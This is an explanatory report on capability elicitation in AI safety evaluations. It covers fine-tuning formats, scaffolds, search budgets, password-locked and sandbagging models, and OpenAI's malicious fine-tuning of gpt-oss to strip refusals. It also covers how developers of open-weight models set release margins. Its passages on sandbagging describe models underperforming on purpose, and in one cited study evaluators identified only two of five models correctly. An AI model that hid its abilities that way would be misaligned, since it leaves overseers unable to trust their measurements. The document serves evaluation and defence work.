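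| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning on long reasoning traces | 16.7% to 56.7% | Outside researchers | Under 4 months for an earlier version |
| METR, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code instead of METR's scaffold | No significant difference | METR | Under 3 months |
| METR, 2026 | GPT-5 | Codex instead of METR's scaffold | No significant difference | METR | 6 months |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | GPT-5 | Codex instead of Mini-SWE-Agent | 33.9% to 49.6% | Leaderboard entrants | Within 10 months |
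| Bölük | Grok Code Fast 1 | Edit format | 6.7% to 68.3% | An independent developer | About 6 months |
| *CODESTRUCT* | GPT-5-mini | Structured edits instead of string replacement | 1.4 points higher | The tool's developers | 8 months |
| Liu and Han | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code instead of OpenCode | 70.1% to 78.2% | University researchers | Not given |
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code instead of mini-SWE-agent | 93.1% to 95.1%, not significant | University researchers | Not given |
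| AISI | Several models | 10 million tokens instead of 1 million | About 25% higher | AISI | Not given |

Bölük's experiment comes closest to isolating format, although his tags also changed the model's input. AISI's token budgets isolate computation fairly well. The scaffold comparisons can't separate format from computation, because a scaffold determines the prompt, the tools, how much history the model receives and when it stops. METR's 2024 improvements and the long reasoning traces also combined several kinds of change.

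### What academic papers leave out

People who rely on published evaluations often can't tell how large the gap might be. In *Frontier Lag*, first published in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records and identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. For 12,668 of these papers, they could place the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150.

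The best model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of the test. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only about three-quarters as much. The lag grew by about 4 points a year.

The size of the lag is uncertain because most papers don't give test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that tests were run 180 days before publication. The median lag rises to 14.84 points if they assume no delay between testing and publication, and falls to 3.83 if they assume a year. Among the 746 usable papers that gave a date, the median was 3.52.

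Undisclosed settings are more relevant here than the use of old models, which isn't an elicitation gap. Only 5.6% of full-text papers on models that could use tools disclosed whether the model had access to them, and only 1.18% disclosed every setting that applied. Readers of the other papers can't tell whether a low score came from the model or from how the researchers tested it.

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how poor elicitation might compound. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a version of SWE-bench, apply nine successive downgrades, such as removing tools or using a simpler scaffold, and end at 9.9%. This drop is not a measured elicitation gap, because six of the nine steps are estimates from other comparisons and the three measured ones also change the model. For example, the scaffolding step, which retains 53% of the score, also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet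 with the older 3.5 Sonnet.

As far as the data in their audit could show, papers with negative conclusions about AI did not test more outdated models than papers with positive ones.

### Whether the gaps are shrinking

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many models on long tasks with tools. The models practice planning and correcting mistakes, which scaffolds used to help with, so a better scaffold may improve performance less than it once did. METR's 2026 results and the convergence in AISI's tests fit this explanation. So does a check by Liu and Han, in which Claude Opus 5 solved almost the same number of hard tasks in a year-old release of Claude Code as in the current one. In Bölük's benchmark, the weakest models gained the most from a better edit format.

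The evidence that RL caused the change is weak, though. Newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, and none of these studies varied the amount of RL while holding everything else fixed. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored above 93% in every scaffold on Liu and Han's larger task set, which left little room for any scaffold to help. The gaps of 8 and 14 points for Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show that recent models' scores can still depend on the choice of scaffold.

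The gap from too little computation may be growing. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, and that performance on its simulated network attacks would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. AISI caps its standard cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates the models' capabilities.

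Comparable trend data are not available for fine-tuning formats. Most recent studies test models as their developers released them, and AISI often has no fine-tuning access. A model that does equally well in three scaffolds might still respond very differently to two layouts of the same training data.

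## How evaluators can test more formats

An evaluator who can do only a few dozen fine-tuning runs should use most of them to test formats that differ in structure rather than wording. With Chapman's chess prompts, fine-tuning removed most of the effect of differences in wording but not the effect of the difference in structure.

### A search in seven steps

1. Write each example once as a plain record, and generate every format from it with a script.
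2. List formats that differ in structure, including one as close as possible to pre-training text.
3. Set the budget before training, and say which outsiders it represents.
4. Train each format at more than one learning rate, and save the model after every epoch.
5. Repeat the most promising formats with new random seeds.
6. Choose the winner on one set of questions and report its score on another.
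7. Publish every format and setting tried, including the failures, with the total cost.

Generating every format from the same record keeps the information constant. In the protocol example, the record would hold the steps, their temperatures and times, and the number of the faulty step. If the script can also turn each formatted example back into the record, no format has lost information. An answer like "Annealing should be at 55 °C" would add information, because the record doesn't include the right temperature. The evaluator should also try richer data, such as corrections or whole reasoning traces, in separate runs.

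Eight formats for the faulty protocols might look like this:

| Format | What the model receives | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | The whole protocol in one message | "Annealing" |
| Step by step | One user message for each step | "2" |
| Document | Plain text without a chat template: a methods section, then the start of a correction notice | The name of the faulty step |
| Repetition | The whole protocol in one message | The protocol again, then "Annealing" |
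| Separate checks | The protocol and a question about one of its steps | "Yes" or "No" |
| Table | Columns for step, temperature and time | "Annealing" |
| Marked copy | The whole protocol in one message | The protocol with a mark beside the faulty step |
| Code | The protocol as a data structure in Python | The index of the faulty step |

The document format is probably the closest to pre-training text. The evaluator can check this by measuring each format's perplexity under the base model, although low-perplexity text hasn't always been the best training data. The repetition format uses the technique that helped GPT-4o at chess. The evaluator could also add a run that mixes all eight formats, since mixed-format training made GLM4-9B better at answering across formats.

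Some formats use more computation than others for the same number of protocols. Separate checks turn one protocol into three training examples, and repetition makes the model write far more before it answers. The evaluator has to decide whether to equalize the number of protocols or the amount of computation, and report the choice.

Testing different numbers of epochs takes almost no extra compute, because one long run can produce a saved model after each epoch. These models aren't perfect substitutes for separate runs. Trainers often lower the learning rate gradually, so a model saved after two epochs of a ten-epoch run has had a different learning rate schedule from one trained for only two. Testing different learning rates takes more compute, because each one needs its own run.

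*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies, recommends splitting the test items three ways. The evaluator examines 2 to 5 items closely to see how the model behaves, uses 70–80% for tuning, and keeps 20–30% for the final score. NAAIMES calls tuning on the final items "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. Its advice concerns prompts and run-time settings, so an evaluator who fine-tunes also needs a fourth set for training. With 1,000 protocols outside the training set, she might examine 5, tune on 695 and keep 300 for the final score.

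### Dividing 24 training runs

Suppose she can afford 24 runs. She could try 24 formats once each, or fewer formats several times. Assume that the formats' true scores have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, as in the estimate from prompting studies, and that seeds and test noise together add 3 points to each run. If k formats get m runs each, the format with the best average will on average be truly better than a typical one by

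E_k × τ² / √(τ² + σ²/m),

where τ = 2.4, σ = 3 and E_k is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. The last two columns give the chance that she tries at least one format from a much better cluster.

| Formats | Runs for each | True advantage of the chosen format | Tries a cluster of 10% of formats | Tries a cluster of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 2.9 points | 92% | 38% |
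| 12 | 2 | 2.9 points | 72% | 22% |
| 8 | 3 | 2.8 points | 57% | 15% |
| 4 | 6 | 2.2 points | 34% | 8% |

Ordinary variation gives evaluators little reason to choose between 8, 12 and 24 formats, but testing more formats makes them much more likely to find rare clusters. A gain of 25 points would also be easy to distinguish from 3 points of noise in a single run.

This seems to favour 24 formats with one run each, but a bad learning rate can hide most of a large gain from a better format. In the LoRA experiment by Alderete and colleagues, a bad rate lowered performance by about 18 points. A reasonable compromise is two rounds of training. The evaluator first trains 8 formats at two learning rates, which takes 16 runs, and then trains the best two formats with four new seeds each, at whichever rate worked better for that format.

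In the first round, the prose format might score 40% again, five others between 34% and 44%, repetition 61%, and the document format 63%. With new seeds, the document format might average 60% and repetition 65%. The document format's 63% was partly luck, so the evaluator should leave the first-round scores out of those averages.

An outsider would keep the best model rather than the average one, so the evaluator picks the best repetition run, which scored 67% on the tuning protocols. She tests it on the 300 protocols she kept back, and it scores 65%, with a standard error of about 2.8 points. Her original estimate was 40%, so the search has moved the result from below the 60% threshold to above it.

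The search could easily have missed the better formats. If a pilot run shows that the learning rate makes little difference, the evaluator should use the first 16 runs to test 16 formats instead. This nearly doubles her chance of trying at least one format from a cluster that makes up 2% of the possible formats, from 15% to 28%.

### Whether the search has gone far enough

One useful check is whether models trained on different formats get the same protocols right. Suppose two models each find the fault in 60% of protocols. If their successes were unrelated, they would both be right on 36% and both be wrong on 16%, so they would match on 52%. A common measure of agreement beyond chance is

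κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

The natural baseline for agreement between formats is the agreement between two models trained on the same format with different seeds. If the same-format models match on 85% of protocols, κ is 0.69. If models trained on two different formats match on 83%, κ is 0.65, and the formats have probably led to much the same ability. If they match on only 60%, κ is 0.17, and they differ in some important way.

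Low agreement would have alerted an evaluator to the problem with the move-by-move chess models. Low agreement can also reveal a danger that neither model's score shows alone. If two models' successes are unrelated, at least one of them is right on 84% of protocols, and an outsider who can check answers could use both.

The evaluator should compare the models' most probable answers instead of sampled ones. High agreement is less informative than low agreement, since all the formats might share the same weakness.

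She can also check whether the best score is still rising, though this is weaker evidence than it seems. If the formats are random draws, the nth one sets a new record with probability 1/n, whatever the distribution of scores. After eight formats, the chance that the best came from the first four is 50%. She would therefore see no improvement over the last four formats half the time, even when a much better cluster exists. If the best score is rising by several points with every new format, she should clearly keep going.

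### Estimating scores over many prompts

Statistical methods can make it cheap to test a large number of prompts. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which estimates how a model would score under each of many prompt templates without asking every question in every template. It models the chance that template i leads to a correct answer on question j as

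P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)),

where θᵢ measures how well the template works and βⱼ how hard the question is. With θ = 1, the model gets a question of difficulty 0 right 73% of the time and one of difficulty 2 right 27% of the time. The evaluator tests a small, balanced selection of template–question pairs, fits the equation and uses it to fill in the rest.

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so testing 100 templates would take 1.4 million answers. PromptEval accurately estimated the spread of scores across templates with about 2% of that total, as many answers as two ordinary evaluations. Across 15 open models, the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points within a subject. The differences were smaller when scores were averaged over all subjects, and the researchers found no templates that consistently suited every model.

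This would help an evaluator avoid a badly formatted baseline before she starts training. It helps less with the search over fine-tuning formats, because each format still needs its own training run. She could treat each fine-tuned model as a "template" and use fewer test questions, which might be worthwhile if experts have to grade the answers by hand.

The method is also least reliable at the extreme percentiles, which a safety evaluator most needs. Maia Polo and colleagues treat the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve. They found that extreme percentiles take more data to estimate, and the best of 300 outsiders' formats would be beyond the 99th. In its simplest form, the equation also assumes that a better template improves the odds on every question by the same factor, so it will miss the pattern if one format helps with questions about temperatures and another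 with questions about contaminated reagents. The method covers only the templates that somebody has put in the pool.

### Trials on models with a hidden ability

An evaluator usually can't tell how much a search missed, because she doesn't know the model's true ability. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability on purpose in a password-locked model, which imitates a weaker model unless the prompt contains the password. The elicitation team works without the password, and the researchers then calculate how much of the hidden performance it recovered:

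R = (S_elicited − S_locked) / (S_password − S_locked).

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 56% after fine-tuning, the team has recovered 90%.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to recover hidden performance on programming, mathematics, explaining bugs and multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple choice took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries little information.

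Bad demonstrations were a more serious problem than too few demonstrations. Performance often stayed far below the hidden level when the demonstrations came from a weaker model, no matter how many the researchers used. They note that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 Anthropic evaluation, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

They also tried training without demonstrations, by rewarding the model's own correct answers. This recovered most of the ability in programming and bug explanation. It worked worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a model so bad at the subject that it rarely produced correct answers to reward. Roger later raised the same exploration problem about chess.

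In a variation especially close to Chapman's question, Greenblatt and colleagues used the layout of the queries and responses, instead of a password, to determine whether the model performed well or badly. Fine-tuning restored the ability about as easily as it had with a password. So ordinary fine-tuning can still elicit an ability that is tied to one format.

But the researchers had created that link themselves, with relatively little training at the end. In a toy experiment, models that had learned the lock from scratch needed 2 to 4 times as much data to unlock. Those models did eventually unlock, which is somewhat reassuring, but they had only 18 million parameters.

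Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally occurring hidden abilities may involve more complicated internal processes and be less prominent than abilities researchers have just trained in. They also designed the method to test for abilities that some prompt could reveal, so it may provide little information about what outsiders could achieve with better tools or further fine-tuning. An earlier Redwood Research post, *Password-locked models*, describes testing evaluations on models that "aren't trying" as one purpose of these models. That situation differs from a model doing badly because an evaluator chose an awkward layout, so success with locked models is weaker evidence about the effects of layout.

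Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, give a reason to take that warning seriously. They changed the models' internal activations along a few directions, without any training, and recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models. In one model they examined closely, the lock behaved like a switch: accuracy stayed low until the change passed a threshold, then jumped. There is no particular reason to expect an awkward chess notation to work the same way.

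Some hidden abilities are harder to reveal. *The Elicitation Game* hid abilities using circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing as well as its answers. Prompting could still reveal the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for programming. Le and colleagues' method also failed on a circuit-broken model.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the test more adversarial. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team had to identify them. The second team classified only two of the five correctly, even when it could fine-tune them. Yet training on a single correct demonstration of the task fully restored both underperforming models. (The team had run out of time to try it on one of them, so the researchers did so afterwards.)

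The demonstration had to match the task. One of the models underperformed only on hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks hardly improved its score on them. Training on a matching demonstration raised that score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so R is about 270% by the formula above. The password score evidently wasn't the model's ceiling, and an evaluator who assumed it was would have underestimated the model by more than 20 points.

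Models that hadn't been trained to hide capabilities also improved. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and an ordinary Llama model gained as much on a set of reasoning tasks. These results are more relevant to data format than the unlocking results because they suggest that ordinary models often have capabilities left to elicit. They may slightly overstate the gains, since the team kept whichever epoch scored highest on the evaluation itself. Some gains also didn't reflect real skill. Several models learned to win nearly every game of tic-tac-toe by repeating the winning moves from the demonstration, which worked because their opponent always played the same way.

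An evaluator could test her search procedure on a locked model. A colleague would tie an ability to a format without telling her which format, and she would use her 24 runs to try to recover the ability. If she failed, she would have good reason to distrust the procedure, but success would be less reassuring, for the reasons Greenblatt and colleagues give.

### Reporting the search

Guidance on reporting is improving, though it mostly concerns prompts and tools. In its protocol, the UK AI Security Institute tells its researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of training, and report both positive and negative results. Its published list of elicitation techniques covers prompts, tools, choosing among several answers, scaffolds, and groups of cooperating models, but not fine-tuning.

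In its July 2026 guide, NAAIMES asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. It also warns that a misconfigured chat template can degrade a model without any obvious sign in the average score. The guide does not specify which practices an evaluator with little money should put first.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices with a section on analysis and reporting. A companion report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommends statistical models that separate the sources of variation in benchmark results. An evaluator could use such models to estimate how much of the variation in her 24 runs came from formats and how much from seeds.

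She could also commit to her list of formats in advance, which would make it harder to stop searching as soon as the score looked reassuring. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a procedure for pre-registering AI evaluations. For the protocol example, a useful report might say that she tried 8 formats in 24 runs, that repetition worked best and scored 65% on unseen protocols, and what the whole search cost.

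### Why a search can't rule out a better format

If none of n randomly chosen formats belongs to a much better cluster, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the cluster makes up no more than

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

of all formats. With 8 formats, this limit is 31%. With 24, it is 12%. Getting it down to 2% takes 149 formats, and a cluster that small would still be easy for 300 outsiders to find.

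Even this assumes that she draws her formats from the same pool as everyone else, when in fact she can list only the ones she thinks of. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same point about prompts, arguing that it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability because an undiscovered prompt might bring it out.

More runs can lower the chance that someone with similar ideas and a similar budget will get a much better result, but they can't cover a kind of training data that doesn't exist yet. Before reasoning models appeared, an evaluator could have tried 149 layouts for worked mathematics solutions without including anything like the long traces that later raised Qwen's score by 40 points.

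## Assessing models whose weights are released

An evaluator's mistake matters more when the developer plans to publish the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that once people have downloaded a model, there is no way to roll back all the copies or ensure that they all get safety updates.

Her estimate also has to hold for much longer. Let S\*(C, t) be the best score achievable at cost C with the methods known at time t. If she retests a hosted model every six months, she needs to know how far S\* could rise in that time, but with released weights she needs to know how far it could rise for as long as anyone keeps a copy and finds it worth using. The cost of reaching a given score also tends to fall, because computing gets cheaper and people publish their fine-tuned versions.

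The developer of an open-weight model may never hear about a better result, because it has no accounts to inspect. In 2026, Anthropic found that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could do this partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees. Nobody knows how many private models have been derived from Alibaba's Qwen, but the American Action Forum puts the number of public ones at more than 113,000.

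### Prompts, hosted fine-tuning and weights

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it. The customer uploads training data, and the company trains and runs the new version.

| | Prompts only | Fine-tuning through the company's interface | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider can change | The prompt and the scaffold | Also the training data and their format, within the interface's limits | Anything, including the chat template and the training method |
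| What the developer can see | Prompts and answers | Also the training data | Only what the outsider publishes |
| What the developer can do about a dangerous result | Block the user or withdraw the model | Also delete the fine-tuned version or close the service | Warn people |

Chapman used a hosted service, so a gap from data format can appear without any release of weights. But the service limited the search, since Chapman couldn't choose full fine-tuning or find out the adapter's size. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* concludes that such interfaces generally offer very limited access, and that most of the fine-tuning studies it assessed needed the weights.

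The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (July 2025) compares what fine-tuning companies allowed. Anthropic offered supervised fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, and Google offered it for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both with safety mitigations. Meta and DeepSeek had published the weights of their frontier models.

A company that hosts fine-tuning can monitor it more easily than it can tell whether a customer's purpose is harmful. The 2,000 faulty protocols would look equally harmless whether a biotechnology firm or an attacker uploaded them. Tech Policy Press, which argues that the US government's risk reviews should cover open-weight models, points out that fine-tuning can remove the safety features of closed models too. Still, a company that notices a problem with its hosted service can shut the service down.

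### How OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 after the most detailed public study by a developer of what an attacker could do with its model's weights. The study tested whether malicious fine-tuning (MFT) could bring the model to OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would advance what open models could do in biology.

Wallace and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. They report that this brought refusals close to zero while preserving general ability. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0% because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model scored above the experts' approximate 20%. Testing only the released version would therefore have given an evaluator almost no information about its knowledge.

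For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, using a mixture of public and internal questions and the protocols with deliberate errors. They concentrated on protocols because early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind experts there. The results on the four main biology tests were:

| Test | Expert score for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
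|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% (consensus) | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% (consensus) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Lower | Significantly higher |

The one-point lead over o3 comes from a near-final version of gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the release version, and in its results o3 comes first on that test as well. SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, ran four more biology tests. The fine-tuned model did about as well on them as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

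For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on a separate professional-level set. The model's score rose by too little to distinguish from noise and ended 3 points below o3's. None of the models could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues think the cyber gains were small partly because the original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. The browser didn't help much either, because the model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time and found something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses at long tasks, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI had also already trained the model extensively to work as an agent.

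They also tried other methods. In biology, taking the most common answer from several independent attempts didn't improve the score. In cybersecurity, supervised fine-tuning and choosing among several possible actions at each step added no more than 4 points. They estimated that solving 75% of the professional set through repeated attempts would take 367 tries per puzzle. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses might be able to make that many tries, but someone trying to stay hidden inside a live network probably couldn't.

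OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded from these results that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without being fine-tuned itself. Fine-tuning would probably have improved those models too, so the comparison is more likely to overstate than understate what gpt-oss added.

### Whether OpenAI tried other formats

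The closest thing to a format test was in cybersecurity. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor to o3. Then they had gpt-oss reword every message, so that the examples would resemble text it would naturally produce, and trained on the reworded version. Neither dataset improved the score.

This is useful evidence that more familiar wording doesn't offer an easy gain. But the lasting gap in Chapman's chess experiment came from message structure, not wording, and Wallace and colleagues don't report comparing structures in either field.

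OpenAI's researchers had less reason to worry about the format of the reasoning the model learned from. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning, so an evaluator can't spoil the result by giving it short textbook solutions to imitate. And gpt-oss already produced long reasoning traces, so OpenAI was unlikely to miss a gain like the 40 points that Qwen got from them. The researchers still had to choose how to present each task, what the tools looked like and what form an answer should take, and those choices could affect how often the model found a good answer to learn from.

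The chat template is another possible source of error, though more for outsiders than for OpenAI. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its own "harmony" format, which separates reasoning, tool calls and final answers into channels. The company says that using the format properly, such as by removing the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, is critical to getting the model's best performance. An outsider who doesn't follow the format might badly underestimate the model even before fine-tuning it.

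Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the maximum because their training sets were fairly small and incomplete and their scaffolds were simple. They also acknowledge that an attacker might add back the kind of material that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. Research published in January 2026 found that the source of fine-tuning data affects how well a model performs on dangerous chemistry tasks.

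### METR's review

Before running its final experiments, OpenAI asked METR and other outside experts to review the method. The reviewers read an early draft, descriptions of the training data, and transcripts from a fine-tuned o4-mini. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. This limit is reasonable for a company close to a release, but it favours small corrections over a broad search. A reviewer who suspected that the whole training approach was wrong would have struggled to propose an alternative that met it.

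METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By its count, OpenAI implemented five of the seven on elicitation, including all four urgent ones. OpenAI added the protocols with deliberate errors after METR asked for training data more like the protocol test. It also corrected that test, which had overestimated performance in an earlier version. But it implemented only two of the six recommendations for additional evaluations.

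METR's figures add up to 8 implemented recommendations, while OpenAI counts 9. The difference may come from METR's request that OpenAI set clear criteria for the High level, which METR considers only partly addressed. Across all the outside reviewers, OpenAI reports acting on 11 of 22 recommendations, including a request to check with its own researchers that it was using the best training settings. That check addresses one of Roger's objections to the chess experiment, that a model trained with a poor learning rate can appear to lack ability.

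The missing criteria make the result very hard to judge. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and o3 had beaten the expert baseline on every biology test it had taken except the one on published protocols. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was therefore somewhat worse than a model near the threshold, but outsiders can't calculate how far below the threshold it was.

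METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions didn't change.

### How other developers test open models

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organization RAND, that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss the distinct risks of open ones. They propose a numbered set of approaches for evaluating open-weight models and check 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. Only one family met the first four, and most met none.

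Independent testers have filled some of the gap, but not the part about fine-tuning. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested it through a public interface. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks. Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

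GLM-5.2 rarely refused requests, so its capabilities could be measured without first removing much resistance. But testing through an interface measures only the unmodified model, so the scores are a lower bound on what someone with the weights could achieve.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models through most of 2025. AISI did no elicitation specific to the open models and says that it probably underestimated them slightly. If a better fine-tuning format would have raised GLM-5.2's score, defenders had less time to prepare than the estimate suggests.

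The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with prompts designed to get around them. It found the model potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that anyone who runs the weights can still circumvent the safeguards.

### Judging a model by what someone could extract

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Z.ai and the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI proposed a much stricter standard (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). Under this standard, a developer should assess an open model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, not by how it behaves on release.

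Four groups might use the weights: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. An ordinary user doesn't need to fine-tune anything, because a professional team can do the work and publish the result. The same is true of the biology start-up that OpenAI's threat model left out, so an evaluator can't safely assume a small budget C just because most attackers are poor.

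The framework combines the model's capability with the range of possible attackers, the setting in which people use it, and society's ability to withstand the harm. Models in its green zone can go straight to full release, those in the yellow zone need restricted or gradual release, and those in the red zone should stay private until the developer has reassessed them.

Simulated tampering brings estimates of a model's worst-case behaviour closer to the true worst case. But the best score from any set of fine-tuning runs is still only a lower bound, unless untried formats would score about the same. Tse and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that ordinary tests give only a lower bound, whereas simulated tampering gives tighter upper bounds.

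### Leaving a safety margin

A developer can allow for untried formats by setting a stricter limit than the real threshold for danger. If m is the margin, it releases the weights only when

S_measured + m < threshold.

Suppose a developer has released ten earlier models, and within a year outsiders beat its measured scores by 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 25 points. A margin of 12 points would have covered nine of the ten gaps. With the 60% threshold from the protocol example, the developer would then release models that scored below 48%. A margin of 25 points would have covered all ten gaps and lowered the limit to 35%. The evaluator originally measured 40% on a model from which an outsider later got 65%, so only the larger margin would have prevented its release.

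The larger margin also blocks every model that scores between 35% and 48%, most of which would probably have been safe. If better methods add 5 points a year, even a 12-point margin lasts less than two and a half years.

The gpt-oss results give a rough real example. On 108 questions about errors in published protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%, so the fine-tuned gpt-oss was at least 12 points short of the experts' consensus score of 54%. The standard error was almost 5 points. A 12-point margin would cover the 4 to 6 points of ordinary variation between formats estimated earlier from prompting studies, but not a rare format that raised the score by 25 points. The consensus score also may not be OpenAI's real threshold.

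Tse and colleagues agree that open models need a lower limit than closed ones, but they leave its size to an overall judgement. This is understandable, because nobody has a good record of past gaps to calculate it from. Developers could start keeping one now.

### Comparing with models already available

Evaluators can also estimate a release's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to what people can already get. This partly avoids the problem of undiscovered formats. If a better format would raise the scores of both the new model and an existing one by 15 points, the difference between them stays the same. But formats that suit one model often don't suit another, so the gains may differ.

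The comparison can also mislead over a series of releases. Suppose the best open model scores 48%, and five developers in turn each release one that scores 3 points higher than the last. The fifth scores 63%, above the threshold, although no developer added more than 3 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

It also matters whether the existing model is open or closed. OpenAI can restrict or withdraw o3, but if an open model matches it, people get the same capability in a form that OpenAI can't restrict or withdraw.

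### Releasing in stages and testing again

A gradual release gives outsiders time to find problems before the weights are public. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model first.

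The delay evidently didn't produce strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude. The researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its weights private, but their result fits what other testers had found with GLM-5.2.

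Two weeks is also a short time to find a better way to fine-tune a model. Outsiders took up to four months to find most of the gain from long reasoning traces on Qwen. A longer stage with hosted fine-tuning might be more informative. Hundreds of customers could try their own formats on harmless tasks for six months, and the developer could then use the best ones in its dangerous-capability tests. If one format raised scores by 25 points, the developer could still keep the weights private.

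Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The restriction gave defenders more time, but a small group of trusted users will try fewer formats than the public would.

Repeating tests after a full release can still help to warn defenders and help the developer decide how large its next margin should be, although the weights can't be recalled. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after a material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or the form of release. Developers make most of these changes themselves. For weights that are already public, the more important trigger would be the publication of a new fine-tuning method that works on old models.

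### Filtering the training data

Filtering is meant to lower S\*, whereas the other responses are meant to estimate it or prepare for it. If the developer removes hazardous material before pre-training, the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences. They cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models with safeguards added later, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

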